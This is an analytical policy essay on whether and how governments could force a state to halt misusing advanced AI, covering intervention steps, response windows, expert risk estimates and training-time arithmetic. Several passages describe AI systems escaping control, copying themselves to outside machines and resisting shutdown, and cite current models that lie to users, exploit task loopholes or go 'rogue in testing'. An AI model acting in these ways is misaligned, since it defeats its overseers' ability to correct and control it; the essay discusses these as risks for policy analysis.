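# Stopping a state that misuses advanced AI: the case for rapid intervention and the difficulty of enforcing it

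## What it means to stop a state that is using advanced AI

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems at least as capable as today's best, including hypothetical ones that match or exceed human experts. A small policy literature covers what other governments could do if one state used such a system dangerously, or came close to building one that nobody could control. Their aim would be a halt, meaning that the state stops training or using a specified AI system or class of systems.

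*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "halt" to mean a worldwide moratorium agreed on by governments. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. It calls the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed for such a moratorium an "Off Switch". Forcing a single unwilling state to halt is a narrower task, but it is harder in one respect, because that state has no reason to help.

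### How developers make and run a frontier model

Developers train frontier models (the most capable of their day) in data centres full of specialised chips, linked so that many thousands work on a single job. The most sought-after chips come from the American company Nvidia. The chips' processing capacity is called compute. Analysts measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100.

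Training turns compute and data into a model. In pre-training, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers set the model tasks such as coding problems, score its attempts, and adjust the weights towards whatever scored well. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%.

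A trained model is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (in effect, weights), according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Running a trained model is called inference. Most users don't have the model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through a website or an application programming interface (API), and the developer can refuse those requests. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model.

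### Why stopping training differs from stopping use

Barnett and Scher estimate that frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Inference can run on far fewer. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists 288 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's Rubin chip and 144 for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT. At those sizes, about ten Rubin chips or twenty Ascend chips could just hold one copy of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, with a few more needed for working memory. A government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would still need a large data centre, which would be a target for intervention.

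A halt on training denies the state a capability that it does not yet have. Developers save the weights at intervals, so they lose time when training is interrupted, but rarely the whole run. A halt on use has to reach existing copies of the model, wherever they are, and how hard that is depends largely on who holds the weights. A foreign company that runs the model on its own servers can close the state's account, but if the state built the model itself, an intervener has to reach the state's own machines. Use is even harder to stop when the weights are public. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it could still have cut off a user of its service, but it has since published the weights, and neither the company nor Beijing can recall them.

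The problem of stopping a state that is using advanced AI extends beyond the two leading states. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Any government with a modest cluster of chips can therefore run a model close to the recent frontier without having trained one.

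Training and use have also become harder to tell apart. Post-training consists largely of a model attempting tasks, which may look much like ordinary inference from outside a data centre. Developers also now use existing models to build the next ones. The best evidence of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

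Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted many of the conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even a smaller effect would matter to an intervener, because a ban on large training runs that still let existing models do research would leave one source of progress in place. Much of Anthropic's speed-up also came from unreleased models, and a state could likewise be relying on a model that no foreign government has tested.

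### Three kinds of conduct

Other governments might want to stop a state from using AI to coerce them, from approaching a decisive strategic advantage, or from building a system it cannot control. These goals call for different kinds of halt, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Coercion is the most immediately available misuse of advanced AI. It includes cyberattacks, weapons design and undermining a rival's nuclear deterrent. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate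 way in, so the result is evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected systems but not to a well-guarded power grid. States also use AI in real cyber operations. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) reports that Chinese systems already power campaigns against American infrastructure.

The rest of this category is more speculative. Remler treats AI help with biological weapons as a concern but does not make the same claim that it is already in use. An attack on nuclear deterrence remains hypothetical. For example, an AI system could analyze sensor data well enough to track all of a rival's missile submarines at once, which would put the rival's ability to retaliate in doubt before any fighting began. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 that improper use of AI "can erode deterrence", but he was speaking in general terms.

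A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival or coalition of rivals could resist the state that holds it. No state has gained one from AI. A government could try to do so by pooling its country's chips and laboratories, using AI to develop better AI, and turning the resulting lead into weapons and defences that nobody could counter. Barnett and Scher describe a similar scenario, in which the United States races to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Which state needs to be stopped therefore depends on which country is making the judgement.

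There is serious doubt that a lead in advanced AI would be decisive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that success in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across a wide range of tasks, "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would still have to apply the technology to particular tasks at a tolerable cost, and sometimes that could fail. CNAS adds that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable. If so, rivals would have to judge how close a state was from signs such as chips and spending, without ever seeing a moment when its lead became decisive.

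The last kind of conduct needs no hostile intent. A state laboratory might let a model design its own successor (recursive self-improvement), and the successor might then pursue aims that nobody gave it, copy itself to outside machines and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of near-term superintelligence (ASI), a strong and contested claim. ASI means AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and none is known to exist. Much smaller failures have happened. The Indian Express refers to several hacking incidents in 2026 driven by autonomous AI agents, and *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions Anthropic models "going rogue in testing". These failures show that developers do not fully control present systems, but they do not establish how a superintelligence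 would behave.

An intervener that wants to end coercion mainly has to stop the state from using its AI. Preventing a decisive advantage may require stopping both training and use, possibly before the state has harmed anyone. A government that built an uncontrolled system would itself be among the victims, so it might welcome help if it understood the danger in time. A single secret project could present all three problems at once, and foreign governments might not know which they faced.

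### Who might do the stopping

A rival state is the most obvious candidate to intervene, since it has its own spies, sanctions and armed forces. There seems to be little planning for this, at least in public. In August 2026, CNAS was still urging the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. Rivals might also restrain one another through standing threats of sabotage, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

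A coalition could bring more pressure, particularly if it included the countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Remler describes present allied coordination on Chinese AI as limited and ad hoc. The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each hold a veto. A treaty body with inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have the clearest mandate, but none exists for advanced AI.

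Companies can also restrict a state's use of advanced AI. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells a single underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A supplier with that much control over access can withdraw it, and its home government can direct it to do so. Gangwar notes that Anthropic pulled earlier versions because of US government directives. Chip suppliers and the owners of rented data centres can similarly restrict training. After the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent capacity to Chinese firms, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases, according to Tom's Hardware.

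However, a company cannot cut off a state that runs its own model on its own chips. A domestic supplier is also unlikely to restrain its own government. Remler points out that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations to support state intelligence work, and the American directives show that Washington can pressure its companies too.

### Capability and national leads in late 2026

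The strongest public models are American. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Tom's Hardware puts Claude Fable 5.2 first at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Anthropic says that its new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds roughly two months for models that American companies hold back before release, and cites an estimate that the top US laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. Other measures show a much smaller gap. Caixin Global (2026) reported a performance gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's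 AI Index in April, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, gave about 3% in October. Both kinds of figure can be true, since a lead of several months may amount to a few points on a test that both sides nearly master. Remler argues for asking what a state's systems can do in absolute terms, and this matters more to an intervener than the ranking, because a model in second place may be capable enough to cause the harm.

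### The five steps of an intervention

Barnett and Scher ask for the ability to monitor, evaluate and enforce. For action against a single state, it helps to divide the work further, because different people do each part and each part takes time. An intervener has to detect the conduct, attribute it, authorise a response, act, and confirm that the conduct has stopped.

Detection means noticing signs that a state is crossing a limit, such as an unusual data centre, a sudden jump in capability or an attack under way. Attribution means tying the conduct to a government. This can be difficult even for something as large as a training run, because a company from one country may rent chips in another. An attack that uses an open-weight model is harder to attribute, since anyone in the world could have launched it. Authorisation is the decision to act, made by a person or body with the power to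 make it. Action ranges from closing accounts to using military force.

The intervener also has to confirm that the state has stopped, a step that is easy to forget. A dark data centre shows that one building has stopped work, but the state may have a second site, or someone may have carried out a copy of the weights the week before. If the halt turns out to be partial, the intervener has to return to detection, now facing a government that knows it is a target.

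In the policy literature, "breakout", a term from nuclear arms control, means a state's rapid move, secret or open, past an agreed or declared limit. The response window runs from the start of the breakout until a response would no longer help. Detection, attribution, authorisation, action and any second attempt must all fit within that window. Governments can save time by running steps in parallel or by authorising some measures in advance. But they cannot act on a breakout they have not detected, so each day it stays hidden leaves one day less for the remaining steps.

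## The argument for a power to intervene quickly, and the objections

Governments could wait until a state misuses advanced AI, or is about to lose control of it, and then negotiate a response. Some researchers think that would be too late and want the power to halt such a state to exist in advance. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some uses of advanced AI could do irreversible harm to everyone, including people far outside the state responsible.
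2. Punishing that state afterwards would not repair the harm.
3. The state could act faster than other governments can agree on a response through ordinary diplomacy.
4. The power to halt it must therefore exist before the danger appears.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that a power to halt a state would work and that it would do less damage than it prevents. Many critics attack these assumptions, while others doubt that the harm would be so fast or so final.

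### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and the motives of people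 and governments vary widely.

Bostrom's "safe first strike" is the example that bears on a dangerous state, rather than his best-known one, in which individuals make nuclear bombs out of glass, metal and a battery. If missile submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect, whichever nuclear power struck first might survive almost unharmed. Each side would then have a reason to strike before the other did, even if neither government were unusually aggressive.

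Better domestic policing would not help, because the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom proposes global governance by an authority that could ban every state from using the technology destructively and send inspectors to check. It might keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state defied the ban. He lists AI among the technologies that could create this kind of situation.

Bostrom also argues that such an authority would have to exist early. Governments need time to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and build institutions, and a few holdouts can delay this for decades. Protection might be needed much sooner than that after a danger becomes obvious, or even before it becomes obvious, if governments deny the danger or cannot describe it without spreading dangerous knowledge. His evidence is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear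 annihilation was possible and still managed only limited disarmament. The lead time of "hours or days" that he mentions applies to individuals who exploit a newly published discovery, so it is not an estimate of how fast a state could move.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and does not judge whether the powers he describes would be worth their dangers. He also acknowledges that the authority need not be legitimate. In theory, a single superpower could fill that role if it were strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

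### How well the premises hold

The claim of irreversible harm to everyone covers fewer cases than it first appears to. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a worldwide halt on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yet they think humanity could probably survive AI-enabled cyberattacks, new biological weapons, wars and even extreme concentrations of power. An engineered pandemic would be irreversible for the people it killed, and a large one would pass Bostrom's 15% threshold. But if "irreversible" means that humanity never recovers, the main candidates are a superintelligence that nobody controls and a state that permanently dominates all others, both of which depend on systems that do not yet exist.

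The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take a broader view. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of 100 million deaths:

- a misaligned system, meaning one that does not act as its makers intend, takes over
- someone misuses a system that does obey
- states go to war to prevent a rival from getting AGI
- successive disruptions weaken societies until they collapse
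- people gradually hand over power to AI systems until they can't take it back

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. This supports the first premise more than the conclusion. A power to halt a single state could address takeover and misuse, but successive disruptions and a gradual loss of power would involve many countries over many years, with no single culprit to stop. The power to halt a state might also cause one of the catastrophes, preventive war.

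The premise about punishment clearly holds for extinction and for lasting domination, since nobody could then punish the dominant state. It is weaker for coercion, because a government that expects retaliation may never attack. Bostrom notes that nuclear strategists widely credit secure retaliatory forces, which both superpowers had by the mid-1960s, with stabilising the Cold War. Those forces could not have undone the damage of a nuclear war, but they gave each side a reason not to start one. The threat of retaliation does not, however, stop a laboratory from losing control of its AI by accident.

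How quickly states would need to intervene depends largely on whether AI comes to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues think this could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for reaching that point range from 2028 to 2033. METR's finding that AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic makes such self-reinforcing progress more plausible, though it does not show how far it would go. If automated research produced such systems within a few years, a treaty negotiation that began after the first clear warning could easily finish too late.

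Another reason to act early, separate from the speed of a breakout, is that frontier AI development may become harder to monitor. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that governments can monitor it today because it depends on a few companies and on data centres that use as much power as small cities. He expects algorithms to improve and chips to become smaller and more efficient, and thinks the resources needed might be too small to monitor within a few years. Miotti is an advocate and gives no calculation, but Scher and colleagues share the worry. If they are right, governments that wait may no longer be able to monitor development by the time they are willing to intervene.

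Preparing in advance would also give states fair warning. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes arbitrary violence from the force used by a well-run state, which people can predict and therefore avoid. The same applies between governments, since a state can respect a limit only if it knows where the limit is. One objection is that a standing power to intervene can fall into the wrong hands, as Bostrom concedes about surveillance.

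### Two fears that call for different powers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, put the case based on loss of control most bluntly. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in TIME magazine, he demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building one. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange through retaliation, though he did not propose that they use nuclear weapons first.

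Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, and they expect someone to build it eventually. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists their reasons for expecting this: AI companies are openly trying to build it and stand to profit, AI could automate its own development, and no law of physics forbids a machine more intelligent than a human.

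Those reasons support the "if" in the book's title. The argument for "everyone dies" depends on how developers make these systems. Scher and colleagues point out that engineers cannot write a goal into a model's weights by hand, and that nobody can predict with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that present methods are unreliable, and it makes it reasonable to expect serious trouble with more powerful systems, but it falls well short of showing that extinction is certain.

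A state might also build a superintelligence and control it perfectly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes MAIM, argues that this would threaten the survival of that state's rivals just as much. The paper describes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overwhelm its adversaries without disabling their nuclear forces, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise their nuclear deterrent, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. Rivals who saw this coming might attack data centres rather than wait. The paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that even the pacifist Bertrand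 Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

The two fears may lead to the same act, such as sabotaging a foreign data centre, but they justify very different broader policies. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous in Washington as in Beijing, so a government that stopped a rival's project out of this fear but continued its own would leave the danger in place. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would therefore have to give up its lead. They would also let people keep using current AI systems, because they want to prevent the next, more dangerous generation.

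A government that fears domination by a rival can keep its own AI programme without contradicting itself. It may even want to speed that programme up, since catching up would remove the threat. But it would also have to stop the rival from using its existing systems.

This second fear is also much easier to abuse. If a large lead is enough to justify sabotage, whichever state is behind can always claim the right to attack whichever is ahead, based on its own estimate of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues think the mutual threat of sabotage could be stable, because no state would dare to bid outright for dominance. But the leader may sincerely believe that it is only defending itself. A state that intervenes because it fears loss of control can show good faith by accepting the same limits, while one that fears domination has no comparable way to prove that it isn't trying to win.

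### The 10% argument

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They argue that even this risk would be unacceptable, so their case does not depend on governments sharing the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Governments already impose strict safeguards, for example on nuclear power, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

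With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. That is a strong reason to spend a great deal on prevention. But enforcement is harder than in nuclear safety, because strict reactor rules only cost money, while forcing a state to stop misusing AI could start a war.

A simple calculation shows what else the argument has to establish. Let *p* be the chance of extinction if nobody intervenes, *r* the share of that risk which an intervention removes, and *q* the chance that the intervention itself starts a major war. If extinction would kill *N* people and the war would kill *W*, then intervening saves lives on average only when

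*p* × *r* × *N* > *q* × *W*.

Suppose that *p* is 10%, that the intervention removes half the risk, and that the war would kill 2 billion people. The left side is then 400 million lives, and intervention is worthwhile if the chance of war is below 20%. If *p* is 1%, the chance of war must be below 2%. These figures are only illustrations. Nobody has measured *r* or *q*, and the answer depends on them as much as on *p*.

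*r* would plausibly be small if the intervener stopped only one state. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A single successful intervention would therefore delay the danger, and whether it also reduced the danger would depend on how governments used the extra time. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on a halt that covers every country. Their argument supports a lasting worldwide regime much more than it supports an emergency strike on one state.

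### What the experts' estimates can support

The best survey evidence that Scher and colleagues offer comes from a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. When asked to assume that someone develops AI that can outperform humans on all tasks, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". So "many experts" do hold this view, but 62% gave a lower figure. The question also covers extremely bad outcomes other than extinction, and the chance would be lower without the assumption, unless respondents were sure that such AI will be developed.

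Well-known individuals have given higher numbers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Their answers are hard to combine with the survey because neither man was talking specifically about extinction. Amodei's company also builds these systems, so he might understate the danger to protect his business or overstate it to make his product seem powerful, and it's hard to tell which pressure is stronger.

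There are no past superintelligences to check these estimates against. The survey also predates the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering), which appeared in 2024, so its respondents had not seen much of what today's systems can do. More importantly, its questions were about AI development as a whole, so the answers don't estimate the chance that one particular state's project would cause a catastrophe, or the chance that stopping it would prevent one. Anyone deciding whether to intervene would need both estimates.

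Hundreds of prominent figures declared in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in late 2025 tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The signatories were not asserting a particular probability of extinction, and some people who support precautions think the worst outcome unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for their 2025 book, quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction but favours "prudent steps" against the worst case.

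### Whether the danger is slow

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against expecting a sudden transformation. They think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take far longer to adopt a technology than laboratories take to improve it. They consider drastic restrictions unnecessary and prefer to make societies more resilient.

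In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND applies similar reasoning to conflict between states. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Many advantages would take years to appear, because scientists would still have to validate new discoveries and factories would still have to make new products. There would then be no single moment when a state could gain absolute dominance, and no obvious time for its rivals to attack.

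This is a serious problem for the premise about speed, at least for domination, because a state can't conquer its rivals with a weapon it has designed but not built. The objection is less persuasive for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A cyberattack doesn't require new factories or the victim's cooperation. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti doesn't explain how, and the model came from the agency's own supplier rather than an enemy, but the claim suggests how quickly a capable system could do damage. A laboratory could also lose control of a model it had never released.

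Mazarr himself does not think slow progress would be safe. He expects a series of serious incidents, most caused by small groups or malfunctioning AI systems, and he accepts that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence would make states more inclined to attack. He also warns that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, so two governments could go to war over a decisive breakthrough that was never going to happen.

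If Mazarr is right that the danger would develop slowly, governments would have more time for diplomacy but no clear signal of when to begin it. The extra time weakens the case for a power to act within days, but governments would still have reason to decide in advance what would count as going too far.

### Whether anyone can win the race

The fear of domination also depends on a lead in AI lasting long enough to matter. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that rivals usually catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about how it had made its first reasoning model, o1, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more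 than 16 million exchanges with its models, and of training their own models on the outputs.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to huge capital investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, public services and researchers who change jobs. They also doubt that self-improving AI would give one developer a lasting lead, since returns in technology tend to diminish and every developer eventually runs short of chips and electricity.

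They argue that a state could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer or disable its rivals. They consider this monstrous and doubt that it would succeed against China, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that this temporary lead is what a rival has to fear, and that finding submarines does not require hacking them. But a state would still need to build and deploy the sensors and weapons to find and attack the submarines, which is slow industrial work that AI software does not easily speed up. Epoch AI found that American models led Chinese ones by seven months on average, which looks too short for this work. Proponents of rapid intervention need to show either that future leads will be much longer or that AI will greatly speed up manufacturing.

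Arbel and Tokson's objection does not remove the other fear, that someone will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it reliably safe. They call doing so "collective suicide with extra steps." If knowledge leaks as readily as they say, this danger is also harder to contain, because a state may have passed its methods to others before it is stopped.

### Resilience instead of coercion

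Governments could also prepare to withstand the harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the US government to make the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. They present this as an alternative both to winning the AI race and to restricting progress.

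Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind, while protecting its infrastructure and preparing its population for disruption. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's AI that way.

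Resilience is a good answer to coercion because better defences reduce the damage from any attacker, including unidentified ones and those using open-weight models, and a government can build them without its rivals' permission. But resilience depends on people still being in charge of the recovery. Good backups would be of little use if a superintelligence had permanently taken power from them, and neither RAND proposal offers a convincing defence against this.

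The two approaches can also work against each other. Mazarr suggests that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that a surprise attack can't cripple it. If every major power did this, inspectors would struggle to find a dangerous project and interveners would struggle to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want nearly the reverse, with transparent data centres far from cities. Governments can strengthen hospitals, power grids and computer networks under either policy, but they have to choose whether AI development should be easy or hard to interrupt.

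### Small probabilities and extreme measures

Extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of preventing it can seem to outweigh any harm. Critics of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* raised this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum. David Mathers saw its call for military strikes as a reason to stop doing "crazy-sounding stuff" because a quick expected-value calculation favours it. Another commenter thought that people whose risk estimates are far above those of other experts should hesitate to take extreme action based on them. A third found the plan reasonable for someone more than 99% sure of doom but "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%.

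Bostrom's scenarios show how far such reasoning can go. He suggests that if ordinary people could destroy cities, governments might lock up anyone with a greater than 1% chance of attempting it, and the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He predicts that frightened societies would respond this way but does not endorse the response.

The same reasoning can justify building the dangerous technology. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. They might still have gone ahead, because they feared that Hitler would take the risk and gain a monopoly on nuclear weapons. A government that fears domination by a rival could similarly persuade itself to build an unsafe superintelligence.

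Defenders of Yudkowsky replied on the forum that diplomacy and sanctions would come before any use of force, and that a ban nobody enforces would not work. They could add that 10% is not a tiny probability. The calculation above also counts the people an intervention might kill, so it doesn't justify every intervention. That limit disappears, however, if *N* includes every person who might live in the future. If there could be ten quadrillion of them, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would count as saving ten billion lives, five times the number killed by the war in that example.

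A sensible safeguard is to require evidence about the particular project, rather than about AI in general, and to require stronger evidence for more destructive measures. For states outside an agreement, Miotti suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. A government could impose these on fairly weak evidence, since it can lift them if it turns out to be wrong, but it would need stronger evidence for an airstrike, which it can't reverse.

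## How much time an intervening government would have

Gathering strong evidence about a foreign project takes time, and a government has to finish that and every later step within the response window. How the window closes depends on the harm. In a cyber campaign, it closes gradually as the attacker disables systems, so a late response still protects those still working. If a state is training a model that could escape its control, the window may close all at once, when the model copies itself to machines that nobody can find.

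### Attacks with an existing model

A state that already has a capable model can attack almost as soon as it decides to, with no construction site or long training run for others to detect. The evidence on speed is thin. The Mythos break-in that General Rudd described took hours, but neither it nor Kimi K3's simulated intrusion was a campaign by a hostile state. Attackers may also hide in a network for months before they do damage, which gives defenders more time if they find the intruders. For the damaging phase, hours or days is a sensible planning assumption.

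Governments are unlikely to negotiate a joint response in that time, so whoever responds needs the authority and the tools beforehand. They would probably have more time if a state used AI to help develop a biological weapon, because someone would still have to make the pathogen, but the chance to intervene would be permanently lost once the disease spread.

### Training runs

Training usually takes longer than an attack, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate:

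training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a hundred times what OpenAI used for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues give. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents together perform

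100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The run therefore takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. A million H100-equivalents would finish it in about 14.5 days. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for smaller runs and clusters:

| Training run | H100-equivalents | Time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 145 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 14.5 days |
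| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about the size of DeepSeek-R1) | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | 12 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | 5 years |

The last row combines two limits that Scher and colleagues propose: a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a ban on unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would need five years to reach the training limit, but a state that took 100,000 chips out of supervision could pass it in about seven hours. The training limit alone would therefore give an intervening government almost no time to stop a state with a large cluster.

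These figures are approximate. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, the 145-day run would take 116 days. Utilisation also tends to fall as a cluster grows, so the state with a million chips might need longer than 14.5 days. The formula fits post-training less well, because when a model practises long tasks, training has to wait for each one to finish. A state can also start from an open-weight model, in which case the formula applies only to the remaining training.

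An intervening government may also have less time than the full training run, because a saved copy of a nearly finished model may already be dangerous. If detection takes 60 days, at most 85 days of the 145-day run remain for the rest of the intervention. The 14.5-day run would have ended more than six weeks before detection.

### New data centres

A state that lacks a large enough cluster has to build one first. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would take 12 months.

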